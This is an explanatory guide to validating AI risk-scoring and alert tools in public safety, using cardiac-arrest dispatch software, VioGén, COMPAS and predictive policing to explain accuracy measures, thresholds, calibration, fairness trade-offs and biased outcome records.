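# Validating AI Decision-Support Tools in Public Safety and Limiting the Decisions They Influence

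## What are AI decision-support tools in public safety?

An AI decision-support tool is software that gives a score, ranking, alert or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. In public safety, those people include ambulance dispatchers, police officers, judges, child-protection workers and the forecasters who issue hazard warnings. Some tools add up points for a handful of facts about a case, while others run neural networks over live speech. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a guide for US agencies, counts automated systems as AI if their predictions, classifications or recommendations influence decisions, and excludes ordinary spreadsheets and databases.

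### Four examples

From September 2018 to December 2019, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested software that analyzed live emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and the patient needs chest compressions at once (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). One model turned the audio into text. A second model estimated, every second, the probability that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest, and when that probability passed a preset level, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the alert came without reasons. The dispatcher could ignore it or send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle. If both the software and the dispatcher miss an arrest, the patient loses minutes in which the dispatcher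 could have talked the caller through compressions. A false alert does less harm, but acting on all of the false alerts would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%.

At a bail hearing in the United States, a judge decides whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. Some courts give the judge a risk score. Court staff enter facts such as the person's age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates, and a formula calculates the risk that the person will fail to appear or be arrested again. A score that is too high can lead the judge to jail someone who would have come back to court, and who may lose a job or a home while in jail. If the score is too low, the judge may release someone who goes on to hurt somebody.

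Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk to victims of violence by a partner or former partner. According to the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, officers enter what they know about the case and the system assigns a level of risk, which determines specific protective measures. Officers can change the level, and they reassess it over time. NDTV's *Spanish police algorithm said woman was at medium risk* reports that a woman at the highest level, "extreme", gets police protection around the clock. Overrating a case uses up officers whom another woman may need, while underrating one can be fatal. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman rated at medium risk who died in a fire at her home, for which police arrested her former partner.

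A flood warning differs from the other three because it concerns a place. The tool uses rainfall forecasts, river-gauge readings and terrain maps to predict the water level or the probability that the river will pass a danger mark. A forecaster or emergency manager then decides whether to warn the public. If a flood comes without a warning, people stay in the water's path. A false warning makes people leave their homes and businesses unnecessarily and may make them slower to leave next time.

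### From data to outcome

All four tools are used in the same sequence of steps, and any step can fail even when the others work. Data about a case enter a model, which produces a score. If the score is above a set threshold, the tool raises an alert or makes a recommendation. A person then decides what to do, and an outcome follows.

During the Copenhagen trial, the ambulance service received 226,130 calls, but the software processed only 169,049 of them, about three in four, because of downtime. A better model would not have helped with the rest, because the software never made predictions for them. VioGén's weak point at this stage is that its data depend on what a frightened person tells an officer and what the officer writes down.

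A model given good data can still be wrong, for instance because it was trained on data from another city or from years when people behaved differently. It can also rank cases correctly but overstate every risk. Choosing the score that triggers an alert is a separate matter, and largely a policy choice. Lowering that threshold catches more real events but produces more false alarms, and engineering can't determine how many unnecessary ambulance trips are acceptable to detect one more cardiac arrest.

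A tool's effect also depends on how people respond to its output. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers who had the alert on their screens still failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests that the software had detected. Spanish police, by contrast, seem to rely heavily on their software. They keep the automatic risk level in 95% of cases, according to the Eticas Foundation's external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) likewise found that officers almost always accepted the software's answer. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough scrutiny, but agreement alone doesn't prove it, because officers should agree with a score that is usually right. Cases where the score is wrong would be better evidence, but an overall acceptance rate doesn't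 isolate them.

Even a correct decision may not lead to a good result. Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests in their group but started giving chest compression instructions in only 64.8%. Some callers could not reach the patient. Similarly, an accurate flood warning is little use to a household with no way to leave.

One part of the system can also make up for errors in another. An experienced dispatcher may catch a cardiac arrest that the software misses, which is one reason a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how the whole system performs.

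### How to read an accuracy figure

Studies of these tools repeatedly use four measures. Suppose a tool examines 100 cases, 10 of which turn out to be real events. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is 10%.

| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the case | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Tool does not flag it | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the tool flags, which is 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves unflagged, which is 72 of 90, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real events, which is 8 of 26, or about 31%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise this tool as "80% accurate" even though more than two-thirds of its alerts were false. The 31% matters most to a dispatcher looking at an alert, while a person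 whose emergency might go unnoticed has more reason to care about sensitivity.

The fourth measure, calibration, is how closely a tool's probabilities match how often events occur. For example, about 20% of the cases that a well-calibrated tool scores at 20% turn out to be events. If the tool in the table scored each of its 26 flagged cases at 30% and each of the other 74 at 3%, it would predict about 8 events in the first group and 2 in the second, which matches what happened. If those scores were doubled to 60% and 6%, a threshold between them would still flag the same 26 cases, so the tool's sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value would not change. But a judge who relied on the 60% score would think the risk was twice as high as it is.

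Risk labels in words are harder to check against outcomes than numerical probabilities. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) gives Interior Ministry figures for Spain's VioGén system, showing that about 8% of the women it placed at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm. The two levels are in the right order, but "low" doesn't specify a rate, so it is unclear whether 14% fits the label. Spain has since abolished the negligible level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme (Government Delegation in Melilla, 2025).

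### Three claims that need different evidence

When people say a tool "works", they may mean that its model predicts well, that the tool helps people make better decisions, or that it makes the public safer. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next.

Researchers can test whether a model predicts well by comparing its outputs with a record of what happened, and nobody has to act on those outputs. In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases and stores its answers without showing them to any decision-maker. Across all the calls it processed, the Copenhagen software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. It also raised far more false alarms. Of its alerts, 17.8% were real arrests, compared with 55.8% of the calls that dispatchers judged to be arrests. Whether the software is the better predictor depends on how one weighs a missed arrest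 against a wasted response.

Finding out whether a tool improves people's decisions requires comparing decisions made with and without it. Blomberg and colleagues did this by showing dispatchers the alerts for a random half of the eligible calls and suppressing them for the rest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it. If the alerts had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so the trial did not show that they improved recognition, even though the model had outperformed the dispatchers. Both rates are higher than the dispatchers' 77.5% because the comparison included only arrests that the software had detected, which were evidently easier for the dispatchers to recognise too.

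Showing that a tool improves public safety requires measuring outcomes such as survival, repeat assaults and whether people are pulled from the water in time. The Copenhagen trial measured recognition, its speed and the start of compression instructions, but not survival. For VioGén, The Star reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall, and also that at least 247 women it had assessed since 2007 were killed by a current or former partner. Both can be true. The deaths show that the system fails in some cases, but determining whether it has reduced deaths requires a credible estimate of how many women would have died without it.

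### Validation, verification and limits on use

Verification means checking that a product meets its specification. For the Copenhagen software, an engineer might confirm that the alert appears promptly once the probability passes the threshold. The product could pass every such check and still be useless, because meeting the specification doesn't show that the alerts help anyone. Validation means gathering evidence that a tool is fit for a stated use, in a stated place, with its actual users. A score that works in one county may fail in the next, and it may fail in the same county five years later because of drift, a change over time in the cases or the data that can make a tool less accurate.

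It also matters who does the testing. The Council on Criminal Justice reserves the term "independent validation" for tests by experts with no tie to the vendor or the agency. Much published research falls well short of full validation. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven of them built a model and tested it on past records, but none of the eleven tested the model on independent data from elsewhere or checked its calibration. Only two of the 18 were randomised trials.

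Since validation covers a stated use, it makes sense to limit the tool to that use. Bounded deployment means restricting a tool in advance to stated decisions, cases, users and conditions, with a way to enforce those limits. The tool gives no advice outside the limits (abstention), and people handle the case by the ordinary procedure.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes a 2018 case in Spain in which a mother asked a court to bar her former partner from seeing their two daughters. Police had rated her risk as low using VioGén, a system that helps them judge the danger of new assaults and assign protection. The judge refused her request, partly because of that rating, and seven months later the father killed both girls. No amount of evidence that VioGén did its job well would have shown that it could also assess whether children were safe on a visit. The system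 now checks for signs that children are in danger and, when it finds them, recommends that the court seek a forensic expert's assessment. But the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2026) specifies that this happens only in cases at medium risk or above, so a case rated low, like this one, would not trigger the recommendation.

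Limits are easier to state for a narrow tool, one built and tested for a single defined task. The Copenhagen software had a single task, and researchers could compare its output with a national registry of cardiac arrests. General-purpose AI, usually a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text that produces text in response to instructions), can summarise a call, suggest a priority and draft a report, and each use needs its own validation. The Council on Criminal Justice adds that staff often adopt such tools informally, without a purchase that would prompt a review, and that the tools' abilities change whenever the provider updates the model.

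### Why agencies want these tools, and how widely they use them

Demand for these tools comes mostly from workload. In an opinion piece, *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, the police chief of Beaumont, California, describes dispatch centres with too few staff, high turnover and rising numbers of calls. The research literature describes similar pressure. Lee and colleagues report that the number of patients carried by South Korea's national ambulance service rose by 9.7% over a decade. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* that dispatch centres commonly have more patients waiting than ambulances free, so somebody has to choose who goes first.

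Agencies also hope these tools will make judgements more consistent. When a caller's account is vague, the decision depends heavily on the individual dispatcher's experience, and even trained dispatchers miss many cases. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised in the first call, close to the share that the Copenhagen dispatchers missed.

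Figures on use are patchy, and they suggest that adoption is very uneven. VioGén is at the high end. According to the Spanish Ministry of the Interior, it held 102,937 active cases on 31 May 2026, 87,005 of them at low risk and 28 at extreme risk, and the local police of 859 municipalities worked fully within it. Ambulance work in the United States seems to be nearer the low end. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 ambulance clinicians, describes the integration of AI there as limited, and Ramos mentions several pilot programmes that handle non-emergency calls.

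*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) cites a 2024 federal inventory in which the number of registered AI uses had more than doubled within a year. The inventory gives little information about public safety because it covers federal agencies of every kind, while cities, counties and states run most American dispatch centres, police forces and courts. A register of official systems will also tend to miss officers or clerks who paste case notes into a chatbot.

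## How is accuracy measured when the event is rare?

Accuracy, in the everyday sense, is the share of all cases that a tool gets right. It is close to useless for rare events. The Copenhagen software processed 169,049 emergency calls, of which 1,110, or about one in 152, concerned a cardiac arrest. A program that never raised an alert would be right about the other 167,939 calls, so it would be 99.3% accurate without detecting any of the arrests. The Copenhagen software detected 85.0% of them, but its accuracy works out to 97.3%, lower than that of the program that never raises an alert. The dispatchers were 99.5% accurate, only slightly better than that program.

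The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025), guidance for police forces in England and Wales, advises against using accuracy for tools that predict or classify. The College considers it unsuitable for rare events, especially where a miss has severe consequences. It recommends precision (also called positive predictive value) and recall (also called sensitivity) instead.

### From sensitivity to positive predictive value

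The positive predictive value (PPV) depends on the base rate as well as on the tool. As a share of all calls, true alerts equal the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity. False alerts equal the share of calls that are non-events, 1 − base rate, multiplied by the fraction of them that the tool wrongly flags, 1 − specificity. Dividing true alerts by all alerts gives

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

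This is Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of new evidence, applied to an alert. For the Copenhagen software, the base rate is 0.66%, so the numerator is 0.850 × 0.0066 and the false-alert term in the denominator is 0.026 × 0.9934. The probability that an alert is correct is therefore 17.8%. The table compares the software with the dispatchers, using approximate counts calculated from the rounded rates that Blomberg and colleagues published.

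| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Arrests found, out of 1,110 | 943 | 860 |
| False alarms, out of 167,939 other calls | 4,366 | 672 |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software's lead in sensitivity, 7.5 percentage points, looks much bigger than its deficit in specificity, 2.2 points. But the 2.2 points apply to 167,939 calls and the 7.5 points to only 1,110. The software therefore finds about 83 more arrests and raises about 3,700 more false alarms. (The trial's own count of suspected arrests is 5,847, some 10% more than these rates imply, so the true PPV may be nearer 16%.)

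With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software's PPV would be 97% if half of all calls concerned cardiac arrests, 78% if a tenth did, and 3% if only one in a thousand did. A developer who tests a tool on equal numbers of events and non-events, which is a convenient way to collect enough events, will therefore report a much higher PPV than dispatchers will see in practice. An agency that reads a PPV figure should ask what the base rate was in the test and redo the calculation with its own.

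The College of Policing's *Appendix 1* (2025) suggests summarising performance in one number by doubling the product of precision and recall and dividing it by their sum. Statisticians call this the F1 score. The Copenhagen software scores 0.29 and the dispatchers score 0.65. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and found that only F1 failed both of their criteria. A model with wrong probabilities can score higher on F1 than the correct model, and F1 mixes statistical performance with usefulness without properly accounting for the consequences of errors. It gives a missed cardiac arrest the same weight as a needless alert, which conflicts with the College's own advice that forces should weigh those harms in context.

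Van Calster and his co-authors recommend the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen event than to a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures only ranking. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even if no case then reached the threshold for an alert. Even a perfect AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a tool is useful.

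### Setting the threshold

Suppose a tool gives a case a probability p of being a real event. If the agency acts, it has a 1 − p chance of acting needlessly, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, and rearranging this gives the rule:

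Act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The harm from a miss or a false alarm is measured relative to making the right decision. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general theory for errors with different penalties. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and the agency should accept up to nine false alarms for each real event it finds.

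The data can't determine how much worse a missed cardiac arrest is than a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a threshold for medical decisions should rest on medical grounds, and they warn against the common shortcut of picking the score that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Mathematically, the shortcut puts the threshold at the base rate. In Copenhagen, that would mean acting at a probability of 0.66%, which treats a missed arrest as 151 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be right, but someone should choose it deliberately.

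Experts may not agree on the ratio either. Clinicians from several countries arrived at risk thresholds from 5% to 40% for performing advanced surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. A 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as needless surgery, while a 40% threshold implies that it is one and a half times as bad. It makes sense to check whether a tool is worth using across the whole range. One way is to calculate its net benefit, which is the number of real events found minus the number of false alarms divided by the ratio. If a missed cardiac arrest is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the Copenhagen software scores 943 − 4,366/20, or about 725, against 827 for the dispatchers. If it is 50 times as bad, the software scores 856 against 847. The scores are equal at a ratio of about 44.

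That comparison treats the software as a replacement for dispatchers, when the plan was to help them. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had heeded every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the city has and who else is waiting for one, and a software vendor is in no position to judge that.

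The agency should decide how much weight to give false positives relative to misses, with advice from practitioners and from the people who would suffer the errors, and write down those weights before it sees the test results. The College of Policing gives forces a workable approval procedure in which an ethics body scrutinises the results and the chief constable signs off the decision to deploy. Its examples show how far the weights can vary. A force can tolerate many false positives if each one means delivering anti-burglary leaflets to an extra postcode, but very few misses if a miss leaves someone at risk of death.

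*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly labelling someone high risk. Those ratios imply labelling a defendant high risk when the probability of reoffending exceeds 28% or about 6%, respectively. Yet according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 31% of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS, a commercial risk score, labelled *low* risk had a new arrest within two years. A judge who accepted the ratio of 15 without questioning it would have to treat the average low-risk defendant as dangerous. That ratio gives very little weight to the harm of jailing someone needlessly, and a defendant would probably weigh that harm differently.

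### How many events a test needs

A tool may miss nothing in a test because the test contained very few events. Suppose the tool's true miss rate is m and the test contains n real events. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − m)^n = 0.05 gives approximately m = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

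Thirty events without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 events, all of them detected. At Copenhagen's base rate, it takes about 45,700 calls to see 300 cardiac arrests. The city's ambulance service handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year, so it would receive that many in a little over four months, but a dispatch centre with 10,000 calls a year would need about four and a half years. A single miss raises the requirement to about 474 events, or 72,000 calls. The calculation assumes that the agency finds out about every miss, which it often can't.

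The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many events the test included. The Copenhagen software detected 85.0% of 1,110 cardiac arrests, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. With 100 arrests, the same result would be compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 78% to 92%, or from barely better than the dispatchers to far better. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a rule of thumb that a test on new data needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. In Copenhagen, that would require between 15,000 and 30,000 calls. A vendor's report of testing a tool on tens of thousands of cases therefore means little until that number is multiplied by the base rate.

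Checking a tool's accuracy for a particular group takes even more data. If a minority accounts for a tenth of all cardiac arrests, collecting 300 arrests from that group takes about 457,000 calls, or three and a half years of Copenhagen's calls. Small agencies will have to pool their records or admit that they don't know how accurate the tool is for that group.

### Testing on later data, other sites and local cases

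Developers usually hold back some of their data and test the finished model on it. This internal validation can reveal that a model has memorised its training cases. But the held-back cases come from the same place and period as the rest, so the test is weak evidence of how the model will perform elsewhere.

Medicine has the best-documented examples of the difference. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the data used to develop them to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the drop arose because patients in the new data were more alike and so harder to rank. Another model seemed to detect hip fractures in X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient characteristics and on details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, the AUROC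 fell to 0.52, little better than guessing. The model had apparently learned much about how the hospital handled patients with suspected fractures. An emergency-call model could in principle make the same mistake by learning how dispatchers in one centre speak once they suspect a cardiac arrest.

A test on later data from the same site checks whether the model still works over time. The Copenhagen software did well on this kind of test. In an earlier test on recorded calls (108,607, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*), it had a sensitivity of 84.1% and a specificity of 97.3%, and both figures were almost the same on live calls. This is good evidence that the software works in Copenhagen, but much weaker evidence that it would work in a city where callers speak another language. Showing that requires a test on data from another site, and preferably from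 several, since a single success could be luck.

The College of Policing requires forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had. Forces start with historical records and then move to live cases, where they take precautions to keep the output from affecting the public. This second stage is much like a silent trial. Forces must lock the model before it begins, because if the model keeps changing, it is no longer the one they tested.

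At each of these stages, testers should check calibration as well as ranking, because calibration tends to fail first. Van Calster and colleagues report how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Its AUROC showed no steady decline over the decade, so anyone watching only that figure would have missed that the model had come to predict almost three times as many deaths as occurred.

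An error of this kind changes the agency's policy. If a tool doubles every risk, an agency that set its threshold at 10% will act when the true risk is 5%. It will be treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, when it had decided on nine times. The simplest check is to divide the number of events that occurred by the number the tool predicted, which should give about 1. This check can miss errors that cancel out, such as when a tool overstates high risks and understates low ones. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues therefore prefer a calibration plot, which shows the predicted and observed rates across the whole range of scores. Rescaling the probabilities often corrects poor calibration, but it doesn't change how the tool ranks cases, so it can't fix poor ranking.

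### Error rates by group and the COMPAS dispute

A tool that performs well on average can still perform badly for some of the people it scores. The College of Policing recommends checking for this with a bias audit, in which analysts split the test data by group and compare the results. The groups should include people who were scarce in the training data. For example, a model trained on domestic abuse records may work poorly for male victims or female perpetrators.

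A high-risk COMPAS score indicated different levels of risk for men and women. ProPublica found that in Broward County, 61.2% of men with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who read the score the same way for both would overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, offered a separate test for women that could have corrected this, but the county didn't use it.

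Race turned out to be a harder problem. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published its analysis in 2016 and counted medium and high scores together as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. These were the results for defendants with two years of follow-up:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
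| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (miss rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest, among those flagged (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to get a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that defendants with those scores were nearly as likely to reoffend in one group as in the other. Other researchers found that the scores were well calibrated by race. The two sides agreed on most of the arithmetic but disagreed about which calculation measures fairness.

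No redesign of the tool could have satisfied both sides. Suppose a score has just two values, 60% and 30%, and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 100 people. The base rate is 51% in group A and 39% in group B, as in Broward County. To match its base rate, group A must have 70 people with the higher score and 30 with the lower. Of the 70, 42 reoffend and 28 do not. Of the 30, nine reoffend and 21 do not. In group B, 30 people must get the higher score, of whom 18 reoffend and 12 do not, and 70 must get the lower, of whom 21 reoffend and 49 do not.

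Among people who don't reoffend, 28 of 49 in group A have the higher score, a false positive rate of 57%, compared with 12 of 61 in group B, or 20%. The miss rate is higher in group B, at 54%, compared with 18% in group A. Each score means the same thing in both groups, and the error rates differ only because more people in group A belong in the higher category.

Chouldechova derived the general relationship:

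False positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores with any number of values. A score can meet three conditions at once only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect: it is calibrated within each group, its average for reoffenders is the same in both groups, and its average for non-reoffenders is the same in both groups. Meeting all three approximately requires being close to one of those special cases. The theorem applies to human judges who estimate risks as much as to software.

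An agency can equalise the error rates instead. With a false positive rate of 30% and a miss rate of 35% in both groups, a flag would mean a 69% chance of reoffending in group A and 58% in group B. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes ways around this conflict, including a model in which people adjust their behaviour to the rule, making it possible to have both equal error rates and equal PPV. That result concerns how a rule might be designed and doesn't help an agency with a fixed set of records and unequal base rates.

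Improving a model's predictions is a practical way to reduce unfairness. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that, in experiments on COMPAS and other data, total unfairness across two measures fell as models became more accurate. Standard methods for correcting one kind of unfairness tended to increase both the other kind and the total.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica's journalists built their dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. A more basic weakness is that the data record new arrests, which depend on where police look as well as on who commits crimes.

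Which inequality matters most depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which everyone labelled high risk gets a longer sentence. If the difference were 12 months, the Broward County error rates would mean that, among defendants who were not going to reoffend, black defendants served on average 2.6 months more than white defendants. The false positive rate deserves the closest attention when a flag leads to punishment like this. When a flag brings an ambulance or police protection, the greater injustice is usually to the people the tool overlooks, so the agency should compare miss rates first.

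## When do past records give a false picture of a tool's accuracy?

Sensitivity, specificity and other measures of accuracy can be calculated only if someone knows which cases were real events. The Copenhagen researchers could check emergency calls against a national registry of cardiac arrests, but police and courts rarely have anything comparable. Their records depend on their own decisions about whom to detain, where to patrol and whom to protect, so a tool checked against those records can look much better or much worse than it is.

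### Outcomes that nobody observed

Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a court. The judges release 600, and 90 of those (15%) reoffend before trial. Nobody knows what the other 400 would have done, because they were in jail. If the judges had released everyone, the reoffending rate could have been anywhere from 9% (if none of the 400 reoffended) to 49% (if all of them did). More records of the same kind can't narrow that range. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome a model learns from.

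The tool's accuracy is just as uncertain. Suppose it flags 40 of the 90 known reoffenders, a sensitivity of 44%, and also flags 250 of the 400 people in jail. If those 250 would all have reoffended and the other 150 would not, its true sensitivity is 85%. If only the other 150 would have reoffended, its true sensitivity is 17%.

A judge needs to know the risk from any defendant, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on these records predicts the outcome only for people whom a human has already judged suitable. Judges may release a few defendants on serious charges because of something reassuring that isn't in the file, such as a relative in the courtroom. The model then learns that people with those charges rarely reoffend, and it will underestimate the risk from everyone else with the same charges. *Bridging Prediction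 and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) says this problem is especially common where decisions screen people in or out, which would include a child-protection agency's decision to close a referral without visiting the family.

### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Judges want to know who will commit another crime, but court data, like the COMPAS records, usually show only who was arrested again.

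Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra data can make a model worse at predicting crime when it learns from arrests. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but the first lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the second in a lightly policed one. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, the first person has probably committed fewer crimes, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. That person is therefore less likely to commit another crime, but may still be more likely to be arrested again. If so, a model that learns from arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will give that person the higher risk score.

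Adding the neighbourhood thus makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime, and a developer who tests against arrests will see only the improvement. The remedy is to leave out any input that, with the other inputs held equal, is linked to arrests in one direction and to crime in the other. Applying this rule requires guessing about unrecorded crimes. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried it on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, they had to simulate the future offences. Whether including the neighbourhood improved the predictions depended on how strongly they assumed it was linked to offending.

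### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Place-based predictive policing uses past crimes to forecast where the next ones will occur, so that officers can patrol there. PredPol, one of the best-known products, borrowed its model from earthquake research. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in the same place, just as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby.

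In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm's predictions followed the police records, and acting on them would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20% more crime wherever they went, and fed those crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted gap in crime between the targeted places and the others grew day by day. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how a feedback loop would work but not how strong it is in a real city.

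*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an imaginary urn to model the feedback mathematically. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the corresponding neighbourhood. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

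If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn settles at a proportion that depends on chance and on the balls it started with, not necessarily at half red and half black. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every possible split is equally likely. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the officer will eventually spend all her time in B, even though the model assumes she is unprejudiced and discovers crime at exactly the true rate. With Oakland data for the two areas with the most recorded drug crime, the correct share of patrols for the busier area was 56.7%, but the share the model assigned rose to 100%.

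PredPol had a good reply to the Oakland study. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports the company's explanation that it leaves drug crimes out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Burglary victims, by contrast, can report the crime wherever police patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the feedback without eliminating it. By their formula, if reported and discovered crimes count equally in the 10% and 11% example, the officer ends up spending about 54% of her time in B, a small error, since the correct share is 52%. However, the formula assumes that people in both neighbourhoods report crime equally readily, and in the simulations of PredPol itself the feedback persisted even with many reported crimes.

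Lum defends the study in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She explains that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check. She adds that crime reports are also distorted, since communities differ in how much they report. The runaway loop is a serious danger for crimes that police discover themselves and a much smaller one for burglary, but records of both are distorted.

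PredPol's founders also studied arrests in Los Angeles. According to The Markup (2021), they found that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the places to patrol. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, who also work from police records, but it doesn't show that either was fair.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require changing the software. If police go to A on 90% of days, the agency discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those from B before updating the model. In the simulations, this moved patrols towards the correct shares, though with a lot of noise. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, and the researchers acknowledge that it might fail otherwise.

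### Alerts that prevent the event they predict

Past records can make Spain's VioGén system look less accurate than it is. If police give a woman rated at extreme risk round-the-clock protection and her former partner stays away, the record shows an extreme rating followed by no attack. Anyone scoring the system against its records will count this as a false alarm, even if the protection prevented an attack.

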